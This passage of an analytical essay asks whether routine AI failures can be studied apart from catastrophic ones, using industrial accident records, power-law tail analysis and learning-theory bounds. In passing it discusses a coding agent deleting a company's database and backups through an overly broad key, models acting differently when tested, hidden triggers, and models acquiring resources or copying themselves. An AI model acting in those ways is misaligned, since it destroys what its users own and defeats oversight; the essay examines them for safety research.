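The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic, arguing in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however carefully people run them. These systems are complex, so their parts interact in ways the operators cannot follow, and tightly coupled, so trouble in one part spreads to others before anyone can step in. During the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, conflicting readings from two pressure gauges added to the operators' confusion. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) applies Perrow's theory to AI.

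Each fault in such an accident may be trivial, and to that extent Perrow agreed that large and small failures have the same causes. But he did not think repairing small faults would be enough, because the danger comes from unforeseen combinations, and every added safety device is another part that can interact with the rest. He also distinguished these accidents from the more common kind in which a component fails in a way the operators understand.

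Other researchers pointed to organisations that had run hazardous systems for long periods without a major accident. These organisations train constantly, keep spare capacity and encourage staff to watch for trouble. Williams and Yampolskiy describe an attempt to reconcile the two schools, in which an organisation may begin with good practices but slowly drift from its written procedures as staff find quicker ways of working. Then an emergency requires close coordination that the staff can no longer manage. In this account, small departures from procedure are a warning, but they can build up for years without causing any loss that would appear in a count.

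Perrow's theory also suggests making systems less tightly coupled, rather than only correcting mistakes. At PocketOS a single command deleted the data and the backups at once, an extreme case of tight coupling. If the provider had kept deleted data for a week before erasing it, the company would have had time to recover from this mistake and from others nobody had foreseen.

### AI as an ordinary technology

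In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect its effects to spread over decades and think that people can control it by familiar means, such as monitoring AI systems and limiting their permissions. In a well-known thought experiment, a powerful AI system told to make paperclips seizes the world's resources to do so. They reply that nobody would give a system such power until it had proved reliable in less important work, where a system that took its instructions so literally would already have failed.

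According to this argument, routine failures protect people from catastrophic ones because they expose a bad system while it can still do little harm. This depends on the system's faults appearing in minor tasks, so it works less well if a fault is extremely rare or if a model behaves well until people trust it. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem that developers can work on before and after release. Their argument also assumes that people extend trust in stages, but the agent at PocketOS got its power over the live database from an overly broad key, not from a record of good work.

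The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh defends a similar continuity in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (2025), which reports a review of 383 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety. Only a very small fraction dealt explicitly with human extinction, and about two thirds proposed or tested practical remedies. She answers the objection that present remedies will not work for a superintelligent system by arguing that safety engineering has always advanced in small steps. Early aircraft inspections, for example, developed into today's strict rules through decades of learning from failures. The comparison is weaker for a catastrophe that leaves nobody able to learn from it, since every air crash left people who could investigate. Her proposal for a confidential database of near misses, modelled on the one in aviation, is a better answer because it would let developers learn before a catastrophe happens.

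*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) compares two kinds of safety work. "Downstream" work deals with a specific application, such as a self-driving car. Engineers begin with a hazard, trace it back to the faults that could cause it and add protection against each. "Upstream" work deals with a general model before anyone knows how people will use it. Developers test for capabilities such as helping to make a biological weapon, and try to provoke bad behaviour.

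Chemical engineers search for hazards with standard prompts, such as asking what would happen if a pipe carried too much fluid, none at all or the wrong substance. McDermid and colleagues suggest that upstream research could give engineers similar prompts for AI. One might be distribution shift, which would lead an engineer to ask whether the differences between French and German roads could put a particular car on an unsafe path.

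McDermid and colleagues still leave room for separate analysis of some risks within a shared method. Aircraft engineers keep a separate category of "particular risks" for failures with far-reaching effects, such as an engine that bursts and cuts the power, hydraulic and fuel lines. McDermid and colleagues place the theft of a model in this category, along with a model's ability to acquire resources and copy itself. They propose that national AI regulators examine such risks, while the regulators of shipping or medicine deal with uses in their own fields. They conclude that upstream safety is a tributary of downstream safety but "also remains a river in its own right".

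### Heinrich's triangle

Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, made the best-known claim about forecasting in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931). He estimated that of 330 similar accidents to the same person, 300 would cause no injury, 29 would cause minor injuries and 1 would cause a major injury. Safety managers draw these figures as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Many have taken the figures to mean that they can prevent deaths by reducing small accidents.

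The triangle combines two claims. One is that the ratio between minor and major injuries is fixed, so that halving the minor ones halves the major ones. The other is that both have the same causes. In a factory where workers often cut their hands and an electrical fault occasionally kills someone, the ratio might hold steady for years although the causes have nothing in common. Giving the workers gloves would then prevent the cuts but not the electrocutions. Conversely, a wet floor may cause both bruises and broken hips, in a ratio that depends on the age of the workers.

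Later counts do not support a fixed ratio. In 1969 Frank Bird analysed about 1.75 million accidents reported by 297 companies. For each serious injury he gave 10 minor injuries, 30 accidents with property damage and 600 incidents with no visible injury or damage. Nobody has been able to check Heinrich's figures, because his original records have not survived.

The evidence on common causes is more favourable. In *Accident versus Near Miss Causation* (2004), Linda Wright and Tjerk van der Schaaf pointed out that people often confuse the two claims, and tested the one about causes on British railway incidents. They compared incidents that led to injury or death, incidents that led only to damage, and near misses. Only 3 of 21 kinds of cause differed significantly in frequency between these levels. They called this qualified support, and the evidence comes from only one industry.

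Patrick Yorio and Susan Moore (2018) studied thirteen years of records from more than 25,000 American mining establishments and found that sites with a larger number of less severe injuries were also more likely to have a death, although the result depended on how they defined severity. This finding is useful for deciding which mines to inspect. It doesn't show that preventing the lesser injuries would prevent the deaths, because a mine where the work is more dangerous may have more of both.

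Managers can learn about a disaster from a minor event only if that event could have developed into the disaster. Research on the precursors of serious injuries offers a way to identify such events. Around 2010 the safety consultancy BST worked with seven large companies to examine non-serious injuries, work that Thomas Krause and Glenn Murray described in *On the Prevention of Serious Injuries and Fatalities* (2012). The researchers judged that only about a fifth of these injuries could easily have been serious or fatal. An arm bruised in a fall from a ladder belongs to that fifth, but a wrist strained at a keyboard doesn't. A company could eliminate most of the other injuries and hardly change its risk of a death. The sorting relies on judgement, and the consultancy had services to sell, but the distinction is sound.

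### Texas City

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. Workers restarting a unit had overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which escaped and caught fire. BP appointed a panel led by the former US secretary of state James Baker to examine safety at its five American refineries.

The Baker Panel reported in 2007 that BP had taken declining personal injury rates as a sign that its refineries were operating safely. Those rates mostly measure events such as slips, falls and cuts, so they are very little help in predicting whether a tower will overflow. BP had managed personal safety with some success but had neglected *process safety*, the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases.

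The Texas City explosion is strong evidence that a decline in small failures does not always make a disaster less likely, but weak evidence against the idea that small failures and disasters have common causes. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the explosion, found that liquid levels had also risen too high in most earlier start-ups of the same tower. Those events did no great harm, and the company did not treat them as near misses. If managers had counted high liquid levels instead of injuries, they would have had a relevant warning.

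### Airlines and other very safe systems

Passenger aviation is a harder test, because crashes are extremely rare and airlines record a great many smaller events. In *Passenger-Mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives about Airline Safety* (2000), Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang asked whether the airlines with the most non-fatal incidents were also those where a passenger on a randomly chosen flight was most likely to be killed. Among major US airlines in the 1990s, they found no sign that non-fatal events predicted deaths, and the correlation was, if anything, slightly negative.

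Careful airlines may report more incidents, so a negative correlation does not mean that incidents make flying safer. There were also so few crashes that a single one could completely change an airline's ranking, and the data cannot rule out a modest positive relationship. Still, a passenger could not have used incident counts to choose the safest major airline.

In *The Paradoxes of Almost Totally Safe Transportation Systems*, René Amalberti (2001) studied systems, such as airlines, that have about one disastrous accident in ten million events. He argued that their operators have already removed the faults that could cause a disaster alone, so the remaining accidents come from combinations of small events, none of which would cause even a serious incident by itself. Reports of single incidents therefore become less useful for predicting a disaster, and adding a new rule after each report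 can make the system harder to run.

Amalberti's argument would explain why minor injuries are informative in mines but incident counts are not in airlines. In a fairly dangerous workplace, the same uncorrected hazards still cause injuries of every severity. In a very safe one, people have already learned most of what they can from frequent failures. Littlewood and Strigini saw a similar pattern in software, where each repair brought a smaller gain than the last.

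AI systems are far from that level of safety. McDermid and colleagues noted that attempts to get round models' safeguards succeeded in tens of per cent of test cases, while engineers in other fields may aim for at most one dangerous failure per million hours. By Amalberti's reasoning, developers still have much to learn from frequent failures. A system can also be very safe in one respect and unsafe in another, so incidents may stop being informative at different points for different hazards.

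### Dragon-kings

Records of the largest losses offer a different kind of test. In many fields the sizes of losses follow a *power law*, in which the probability of a loss greater than *x* is proportional to *x*<sup>−α</sup>. The smaller the exponent *α*, the heavier the tail. One interpretation is that a single mechanism produces events of every size. A large earthquake, for example, may begin just like a small one but fail to stop. If so, an analyst can estimate the exponent from the many small events and use it to estimate how often large ones will occur.

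The physicist Didier Sornette proposed that some extreme events, which he called *dragon-kings*, are larger or more frequent than the power law for smaller events would predict. In his account, an additional mechanism, such as positive feedback, amplifies them. An analyst who extrapolated from smaller events would then underestimate the danger.

Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette looked for such events in the history of nuclear energy in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015). They collected 174 accidents from 1946 to 2014, each of which killed someone or did at least $50,000 of damage. They converted costs to 2013 dollars and counted each death as $6 million. Fukushima accounted for nearly 60% of the total cost.

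To study the tail, they used only accidents that cost more than 20 million dollars. The number of these per reactor fell from the 1970s onwards and levelled off after Chernobyl, at about two or three a year for every thousand reactors. The median cost also fell, from 283 million dollars for the 44 accidents before 1980 to 77 million for the 59 after it. But the tail became heavier. Before 1980 it shrank exponentially, while the later accidents fitted a power law with an exponent of about 0.55. For a cost *x* in millions of dollars, that means

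$$\Pr(X > x) = \left(\frac{20}{x}\right)^{0.55}$$

About 8% of these accidents would cost more than 2 billion dollars, and about 0.6% would cost more than 200 billion. Because its exponent is below 1, this distribution has an infinite average unless something limits the largest loss. Wheatley and colleagues estimated an average yearly loss of about 1.5 billion dollars if no accident could be worse than Fukushima, and about 5.5 billion if one could be ten times worse. The estimate thus depends heavily on whether an accident of that size, which has never happened, is possible.

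These figures are evidence against the idea that preventing ordinary accidents prevents disasters in the same proportion. If it did, the mix of sizes would have stayed the same as accidents became rarer. Wheatley and colleagues suggest that safety measures introduced after Three Mile Island suppressed moderate accidents but not extreme ones. They acknowledge that the industry may also have begun to report more small accidents, which would lower the median without any change in safety. A heavier tail also doesn't prove that each reactor became more likely to have a huge accident, because accidents as a whole became rarer.

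The evidence for dragon-kings came mainly from data on radiation. Wheatley and colleagues used a scale on which each extra point means ten times as much radiation. Most accidents followed a power law up to a magnitude of about 5. Four others (Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, Fukushima and Kyshtym, in the Soviet Union) formed a cluster between 7 and 8. A model with a separate group for the largest accidents fitted the data better than a model with one group (*p* = 0.04). If there were only one group, an improvement at least this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time.

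That result rests on 15 accidents, including the four in the cluster. The researchers also chose the two-group model after noticing the cluster, which makes the evidence weaker than the *p*-value suggests. For financial damage, the three largest accidents gave *p*-values of around 0.1, and the researchers said the sample was too small to characterise a separate group. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015), which depends on the same few disasters, also concludes that the largest nuclear accidents are dragon-kings, but acknowledges that the shape of the data weakened its tests.

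Janczura and Weron (2011), in *Black swans or dragon kings?*, devised a simple test for such outliers. They fitted a power law to the largest 10% of observations but left out the top 1%, so that the suspected dragon-kings could not distort the fit. They then calculated how far the observed proportion of events above a size *x* might stray from the curve by chance. For *n* observations and a fitted curve *bx*<sup>−α</sup>, 95% of results should lie within

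$$b x^{-\alpha} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{b x^{-\alpha}\,(1-b x^{-\alpha})}{n}}$$

An event outside this range may be a dragon-king. (The formula is an approximation for large samples, and it becomes unreliable where only one or two events lie beyond *x*.)

Losses from American catastrophes between 1990 and 2004 included no dragon-kings. Even the three largest, from Hurricane Andrew, the Northridge earthquake and the attack on the World Trade Center, lay within the expected range. An earlier study had fitted a curve to all the losses from the 1990s, and the hurricane and the earthquake had looked like outliers on that curve. The effect of the choice of curve was even clearer for falls in the NASDAQ share index. Janczura and Weron found no outliers when they fitted a curve only to the large falls, but when they fitted the same type of curve to all 1,543 falls, nearly all of the largest 10% were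 outliers. They concluded that whether an event counts as a dragon-king depends on the model.

Electricity prices in New South Wales did produce outliers, in nearly all daytime hours, and the researchers could also explain them. Buyers cannot store electricity, so some regularly bid the maximum price to secure a supply. When power is short, those bids can push the price far beyond the cost of production. Knowing the mechanism is more convincing than an outlier test alone. A threshold is also physically plausible for nuclear accidents, since a reactor that loses its cooling can melt and break through barriers that would have contained a smaller leak.

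A dragon-king, an accident made unusually large by an extra mechanism, can still begin with an ordinary failure. One of the early failures at Three Mile Island was a valve that stuck open. The extra mechanism explains how the accident grew, and engineers may need special knowledge to interrupt that mechanism, but they could also have stopped the accident by noticing or repairing the valve. An outlier test therefore cannot show whether large and small failures start from the same causes.

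### From industrial records to learned systems

Industrial evidence applies most directly to the organisations that build and use AI. A company that deploys coding agents decides who holds the access keys, who reads the error reports and whether anyone has tested the backups, much as a refinery decides how to maintain its valves. The accident records also suggest that such a company should count an agent's attempts to use a key for something other than its purpose, even if a safeguard blocks every one. Those attempts are more like the high liquid levels at Texas City, while typing errors and failed programs resemble the cuts and falls there.

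The records are much less useful for estimating how often an AI system will cause a disaster. Wheatley and colleagues had almost seventy years of accident records and still could not confidently establish the shape of the distribution's tail. The pattern also changed around 1980, so earlier accidents were a poor guide to later ones. AI developers often replace a model within months, and a new model may fail in new ways.

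Another difference is that many AI systems can fail together. When a refinery worker misreads a gauge, workers elsewhere don't all make the same mistake at the same moment. But thousands of companies may run the same AI model, and McDermid and colleagues point out that even different models will probably have similar limitations if developers trained them on the same data. The industrial ratios between small and large losses come from plants that mostly failed separately, so they may not hold for AI systems.

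A trained model might recognise a test and behave differently in use, whereas equipment does not change its behaviour because an inspector is present. People sometimes do, and they may also hide their mistakes, so safety engineers treat low incident counts with suspicion. The causes of a model's behaviour also lie partly in its training, which has no close counterpart in a valve or a pipe. Refinery and airline records cannot show whether the training that makes a model cut corners on small tasks also makes it dangerous on important ones. Researchers have to test that on the models themselves.

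## The conditions under which separate analysis is justified

A refinery engineer can study cuts and falls separately from explosions because the engineer knows the plant well enough to tell which events could lead to others. Nobody understands trained models that well. Some researchers have therefore tried to specify the conditions that a model and its surroundings must meet before anyone can safely study routine failures separately from catastrophes. Much of this work comes from learning theory, in which researchers state their assumptions and prove what follows from them.

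### The low-stakes setting

Christiano's 2021 proposal makes this position precise by calling a situation *low-stakes* if people care very little about any small number of decisions. Only the system's average behaviour then matters, taken over a period much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain it. A program that recommends films meets this condition, but a coding assistant that can delete a live database does not, nor does any group of AI systems that could quickly seize resources or corrupt their own training.

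The formal version concerns a system that makes a sequence of decisions. Take one of them, and suppose that the system gives a particular output now and acts as people intend on every later occasion. The *utility* of that output is the expected value of everything that follows. Three numbers describe the setting:

- *ρ* (the Greek letter rho) is the largest possible difference in utility between two outputs for the same decision, or the most that one wrong decision can cost.
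- *k* is the delay before retraining, counted in decisions. Developers can use the data from one decision to change how the system behaves *k* decisions later.
- *T* is the total number of decisions.

The goal is a limit on *regret*, the total shortfall of a learning system against a stated standard. The standard here is an aligned model, one that acts as people intend throughout. Christiano's target is a total regret of order

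$$\rho\,k\,\sqrt{T}$$

which means at most this quantity times some fixed constant. The average regret per decision is then of order *ρk*/√*T*, which shrinks as the system makes more decisions.

Suppose that one wrong decision costs at most 100 dollars and that retraining lags 1,000 decisions behind, so that *ρk* is 100,000 dollars. With the constant ignored, the bound works out as follows:

| Decisions (*T*) | Bound on total regret | Bound per decision |
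|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 100 million dollars | 100 dollars |
| 10^10 | 10 billion dollars | 1 dollar |
| 10^12 | 100 billion dollars | 10 cents |

After a million decisions, the bound is useless because no decision could cost more than 100 dollars anyway. After a trillion, it limits the average loss to 10 cents per decision. The total keeps growing, but a company can accept this if the value of the system's work grows in proportion to the number of decisions.

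### Why average performance is then enough

Christiano's argument splits the total regret into separate decisions. Let *U<sub>t</sub>* be the utility at decision *t*, *y<sub>t</sub>* the system's actual output and *y*\*<sub>t</sub> the aligned model's output. Then

$$\text{regret} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\,U_t(y^*_t) - U_t(y_t)\,\big]$$

The utility of the actual output is defined on the assumption that the system will act as intended from the next decision onwards, so *U<sub>t</sub>*(*y<sub>t</sub>*) equals *U*<sub>t+1</sub>(*y*\*<sub>t+1</sub>). Neighbouring terms in the sum therefore cancel, leaving the difference in utility between acting as intended throughout and what the system actually did. No single term can exceed *ρ*.

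If developers could measure these utilities, they could train on them directly. After each decision they would adjust the model a little in the direction that would have done better. Small adjustments leave a bad starting model in place for a long time, at a cost proportional to 1/*η*, where *η* is the size of the adjustment. Large ones make the model overreact to each new case, at a cost proportional to *ηT*. The total cost therefore has the form

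$$\frac{a}{\eta} + b\,\eta\,T$$

for some constants *a* and *b*. It is smallest when *η* is √(*a*/*bT*), and there it equals 2√(*abT*), which is where the square root in Christiano's target comes from.

This reasoning does not require future inputs to resemble past ones. When the inputs change, the system may do badly until it is retrained on the new cases. In the example, a new kind of request could cost at most 100,000 dollars before the first mistake on it influenced the model. Developers can therefore train on whatever cases arise and watch the average, without having to anticipate the difficult ones. An input that occurs once in ten million tasks still has almost no effect on training, but a mistake on it can cost at most 100 dollars.

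Because *k* counts decisions rather than days, it rises with a system's popularity. If a service answers a billion requests a week and its developers retrain it weekly, *k* is a billion, and at 100 dollars a mistake the possible damage before retraining is 100 billion dollars. On Christiano's formula, the bound per decision would not fall below 100 dollars until the service had made 10^18 decisions. A scheme in which *k* separate learners take turns has a better bound, because each learner gets its feedback before its next decision, and their combined regret grows as √(*kT*). Even that bound is uninformative until the service has answered more than a billion requests.

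Nobody can measure the utilities exactly, since the right decision may depend on facts that emerge years later. Christiano meant the low-stakes setting to isolate this problem of finding a good objective to train on. He thought great harm could still build up in that setting through many small decisions that people did not understand.

### Irreversible losses and the bound

The imaginary coding assistant could delete data worth 2 million dollars, so *ρ* is 2 million. With *k* still at 1,000, the bound after ten billion tasks is 20,000 dollars a task, although the assistant's true expected loss is 30 cents. Lowering the bound to 1 dollar would take 4 × 10^18 tasks. A deletion happens only once in ten million tasks, but this does not lower the bound, because *ρ* depends on the largest possible loss and not on its probability.

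The bound is meaningless when a loss can't be reversed. Suppose that one decision can destroy everything of value that the system affects, worth *V* in total. Then *ρ* equals *V*, and the bound, *Vk*√*T*, is larger than the most that anyone could lose, so every system satisfies it, including one that causes the disaster on its first day. Retraining doesn't help either, because nothing of value would be left by the time the model improved. Christiano therefore said that the bound is meaningful only when *ρk*, the damage possible before retraining, is small compared with the total value at stake.

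Stakes depend on a system's surroundings, so engineers can sometimes lower them, for example by keeping deleted data recoverable for a time. But engineers who want to rely on low stakes have to know how large *ρ* is, and average test results don't measure it. They have to search for the worst harm that any single decision could do. An estimate of *ρ* based on the intended purpose of PocketOS's key would have been far too low. Searching for keys that can do more harm than their purpose suggests is a form of hazard analysis, like that done by refineries and aircraft makers. A developer who analyzes routine failures separately still needs to study catastrophic ones, if only to show that the separation is safe.

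### Doubts about the division

The guarantee behind Christiano's argument has been proved only for convex losses. A convex loss is shaped like a bowl, so a procedure that keeps moving downhill approaches the lowest point. A neural network's loss has many hollows, and the same procedure may settle in a poor one. Christiano acknowledged this gap and gave an informal argument for expecting a similar result with neural networks. If training can't find the best possible network, that should hurt an aligned model as much as an unaligned one, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find. The experiments he knew of were broadly consistent with this, and he was ready to change his mind if later ones were not. One reader objected that this comparison might make a bad system look good, because the people the system replaced could have done better than any model that training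 can find.

Rohin Shah, who summarised the proposal for the *Alignment Newsletter*, agreed that it was useful but doubted that it was an especially clean way to divide the problem. He liked it mainly because it matched his intuitions about the split, and saw it as a way to set distribution shift aside for now. He thought other assumptions were about as clean, such as that a system is trying to maximise the true reward function, the rule that scores how good an outcome is. Christiano replied that he didn't know what this would mean for a new kind of input if one could reasonably extend the rule to it in several ways.

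The exchange led Shah to prefer low stakes for a different reason. Low stakes is an assumption about the environment rather than the AI system, so a researcher can't so easily assume away the problem. Christiano thought this might be the core of its appeal, but he admitted some circularity remained because the utilities in his definition depend on how developers train the system. He also said he could define the low-stakes part of the problem but did not quite know how to formulate the part about catastrophes.

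### Learning when some errors are irreparable

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proposed a formal model of high-stakes failures. They use "catastrophe" for any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error or a vehicle crash as well as larger disasters. Most learning algorithms with proven regret bounds in effect try every possible behaviour and keep what works. That is reasonable only if no single mistake does too much harm, so it is unsuitable for a surgical robot.

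In their model, a learner faces *T* inputs in turn and chooses an action for each. The payoff of an action is the probability that it avoids catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The probability of getting through all *T* steps safely is therefore the product of the payoffs:

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$$

where *μ<sub>t</sub>*(*x<sub>t</sub>*, *y<sub>t</sub>*) is the payoff of action *y<sub>t</sub>* on input *x<sub>t</sub>*.

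Plaut and his co-authors require the total regret, not just the average, to approach zero as the number of steps *T* increases, because catastrophe can be almost certain even when its average chance per step is low. Suppose the chance at each step is 1/√*T*. The average goes to zero as *T* grows, which would satisfy the usual standard. Yet over 10,000 steps the chance is 1% at each, and the probability of surviving them all is 0.99^10,000, or about 2 in 10^44.

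No learner could reliably avoid catastrophe through trial and error alone, since any untried action might be fatal. In the model, the learner can ask a mentor, such as a doctor who supervises an AI surgeon, what they would do with the current input. Regret is the gap between the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe and the learner's. The share of steps on which the learner asks for help should also fall towards zero.

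It needs some way to apply the mentor's advice to new inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalisation*, which means that an action the mentor would take on one input is nearly as safe on a similar input. If *π*(*x*) is the mentor's action on input *x*, then for some constant *L*

$$|\mu_t(x,\pi(x)) - \mu_t(x,\pi(x'))| \le L\,\lVert x - x'\rVert$$

The right-hand side is *L* times the distance between the two inputs. A medical system that has learned to treat a patient with a 3-millimetre spot on an X-ray could therefore apply what it learned to a 3.1-millimetre spot.

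These two assumptions are not sufficient. If the mentor's rule can be arbitrarily complicated, any learner that asks on a vanishing share of steps is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even though the mentor would certainly avoid one. The proof divides the possible inputs into many small sections and chooses the right action in each independently, so advice about one section is useless in another. With a million steps, 10,000 sections, 1,000 questions and *L* = 1, the learner has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. It will be wrong on roughly 450,000 steps, each with an average 1 in 40,000 chance of catastrophe, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether is about 1 in 77,000. Asking 10,000 well-placed questions would solve this example, but for any learner whose questions become rare, some version of the problem has too many sections to cover.

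The positive result also limits how complex the mentor's rule can be. The rule must belong to a known class with a finite *VC dimension*, which is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. The inputs must also not be too concentrated in any one region. If an adversary can choose the inputs freely, the class must have a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter condition. These conditions are standard for learning when no mistake is catastrophic, so Plaut and colleagues conclude that a class of rules learnable in ordinary circumstances is also learnable in dangerous ones if the learner can ask for help.

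The algorithm has two parts. Hedge, an ordinary learning method, limits the number of mistakes by keeping a weight for each candidate rule and lowering the weights of rules that disagree with the mentor. A separate check measures how far the current input lies from earlier inputs on which the mentor recommended the action that Hedge proposes, and the algorithm queries the mentor if the distance is too great. Local generalisation then limits how bad each mistake can be. For inputs with *n* dimensions, the expected regret is of order *T*^(−1/(2*n*+1)) and the expected number of queries is of order *T*^((4*n*+1)/(4*n*+2)), ignoring logarithms and constants.

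Because of those exponents, the guarantee weakens quickly as the inputs gain dimensions. Over 10^12 steps with one-dimensional inputs, the formulas give a regret of about 0.01% and questions on 1% of steps. With ten dimensions, the regret rises to 27% and the questions to 52% of steps. Neural networks usually represent their inputs with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and at that size the result provides almost no assurance for any realistic number of steps.

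The theory partly supports separate analysis, because the danger of catastrophe changes the goal from a low average loss to a low total loss, and the remedy from correcting mistakes to asking for help before acting. It also partly supports a single account, because the algorithm that avoids catastrophes contains an ordinary learner and works only where ordinary learning would have worked. A developer who followed this design would improve routine performance by the usual means and put most of the extra effort for preventing catastrophes into recognising unfamiliar inputs.

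### Later extensions

A surgical robot can avoid disaster simply by never operating. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, asked whether a learner can avoid disaster and still do useful work when its actions permanently change the situations it meets later. They illustrate the difficulty with a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to permanently high reward and another to permanently low reward. A learner without outside knowledge can't tell which is which.

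Researchers have avoided this problem by assuming that every error is recoverable, by giving the learner enough knowledge in advance, or by providing help. Others have redefined success by comparing the learner with an ideal system only from the situation the learner has already reached. By that standard, a learner in Hell performs perfectly, because no action there is better than any other. Plaut and colleagues start the learner and the mentor from the same place and let each follow its own path, so a learner that enters Hell loses almost everything relative to a mentor in Heaven.

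Plaut and colleagues proved that the earlier algorithm also gets nearly as much average reward as the mentor in such environments. One wrong step can spoil all the steps that follow, so over *T* steps the regret in reward may be about *T* times the regret in avoiding catastrophe. The regret in avoiding catastrophe shrinks towards zero, so the average loss of reward does too. If it only stayed constant, the learner could keep losing a fixed share of its reward. The improvement is again very slow for inputs with many dimensions. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because it has to measure perfectly how unfamiliar a situation is, which no existing detector can do.

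Mentors are expensive, and a system may have to act when none is available. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with the option of doing nothing. On each input, the learner either abstains, for a reward of zero, or commits to an existing policy, for a reward that is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The policy works well on familiar inputs, and its reward changes only gradually as inputs become less familiar.

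The paper's first result shows how a bounded loss protects ordinary learning. Suppose the chance of an input lying more than a distance *r* from familiar ones is 1/*r*, for *r* above 1. The average distance is then infinite. If the loss grows in proportion to distance, a learner that commits on its first input without looking at it has infinite expected regret, which no later success can offset. Standard algorithms begin this way, by trying every action at least once. They are safe when rewards are bounded, or at least have a bounded expected value, because each trial then has a limited expected loss.

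Caution can also fail. If every input is extremely unfamiliar, committing might earn 1 each time or might be ruinous, and the learner can find out which only by committing. It must either risk ruin or give up all the possible gains.

Liaw and Plaut use an algorithm that draws a boundary around the familiar inputs at a distance of ln *T* and always abstains beyond it. Inside the boundary, the algorithm commits until the evidence shows that a particular region is harmful. Since rewards change gradually, a mistake there can do only limited harm. The boundary in effect creates a low-stakes setting where the algorithm can use trial and error.

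How much reward the learner loses by abstaining depends on the tail of the input distribution. For *T* = 10^12 inputs, the boundary beyond which it abstains is at distance ln *T*, or about 27.6. If the chance of exceeding distance *r* is *e*^(−*r*), about one input lies beyond the boundary. If the chance is 1/*r*, about 36 billion do, and the learner loses any reward it could have received on them. Heavy-tailed inputs can therefore make the learner lose much more reward, even when separate analysis remains possible.

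The model assumes that doing nothing is always safe, which is true of a program that recommends investments but not of a car in the fast lane of a motorway. Liaw and Plaut also note that none of the errors in the model is strictly irreparable, since a long enough run could make up for any finite loss. A longer run can't make up for the death of a patient or the end of a company, and they suggest models with inescapable traps as an alternative.

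### Separation of scales in physics

Physicists have long studied large and small things separately. An engineer can design a safe bridge without quantum mechanics, although quantum mechanics governs every atom in it. The engineer needs a few properties of steel, such as its stiffness, strength and density. These properties come from the behaviour of atoms, but once the engineer knows them, further facts about individual atoms would not change the design.

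*Renormalization* is a family of techniques for deriving such simpler descriptions by averaging out fine detail and keeping the few quantities that still matter at a larger scale. In a roadmap for PIBBSS, an AI safety research organisation, Lauren proposes to adapt these techniques to neural networks. The roadmap defines separation of scales as a form of *conditional independence*. With the large-scale quantities held fixed, the small-scale details make no further difference. One way to write this is

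$$\Pr(Y \mid M, m) = \Pr(Y \mid M)$$

where *Y* is the outcome of interest, *M* the large-scale description and *m* the small-scale details. For a bridge, *Y* might be whether it holds under a given load, *M* the properties of its steel and *m* the positions of the atoms. For a neural network, the roadmap suggests individual parameters or activations as the details and aggregate features, patterns to which many parameters contribute, as the large-scale quantities.

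The definition allows the two levels to have related causes. A bridge's strength comes entirely from its atoms, but engineers can still ignore them. So even proof that large and small failures have the same causes would not show that people must study them together.

Physics also has cases where the separation fails. The roadmap mentions glasses as materials whose large-scale behaviour depends on microscopic detail. At a *critical point*, such as the temperature at which a magnet loses its magnetism, interactions at every scale matter, so a description has to cover them all. Power laws similarly have no typical size. If the losses from AI failures follow a power law, as the costs of nuclear accidents after 1980 appeared to do, no natural gap separates routine failures from catastrophic ones.

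Large differences in scale make physics manageable. An atom is about ten billion times smaller than a metre-long steel beam, and the movements of individual atoms average out. Lauren acknowledges that neural networks have no comparable hierarchy of levels many orders of magnitude apart, which makes it less clear what a useful large-scale description would be. It is also uncertain whether an abstract notion such as deception corresponds to anything these techniques could find in a network. The roadmap describes the expected relationship with physics as "a rich analogy rather than a strict correspondence".

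The physics concerns levels of description, and applying it to failures of different sizes requires a second analogy. A beam is made of atoms, but a database deletion is not made of spelling mistakes, and averaging many spelling mistakes produces only an error rate. The physics therefore provides no evidence that routine and catastrophic failures are separable.

Conditional independence suggests a useful test for whether two kinds of failure can be analysed separately. Suppose an analyst already knows a coding assistant's general ability, its permissions and the safeguards around it. Spelling mistakes and catastrophic deletions then need joint study only if the rate of spelling mistakes would still change the analyst's estimate of how likely a deletion is. The two rates might be strongly correlated across assistants, because weak models do badly at everything, but the spelling rate might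 add nothing once the analyst knew each model's ability. By this test, BP could largely have left injury rates out of any estimate of the danger at Texas City, but it would have had to include liquid levels.

### Four conditions

Two of the conditions for studying routine failures separately follow directly from Christiano's bound. A single wrong decision must do limited harm, and developers must be able to correct the system before the harm from such decisions adds up to an unacceptable level.

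Separate analysis also requires the relation between typical and extreme behaviour to stay stable. If it does, developers can examine the extremes once and then work on everyday performance without re-examining them after each change. The imaginary coding assistant violated this condition when wider access halved its small errors and doubled its deletions. Local generalisation is the same condition applied to inputs instead of changes to the system. A hidden trigger like the one the Alignment Research Center described would break it, because two almost identical requests could have opposite results if only one contained the solution to the puzzle. Plaut and his co-authors could answer that a better measure of similarity would rate those requests as very different, but its designer would have to know that the solution mattered.

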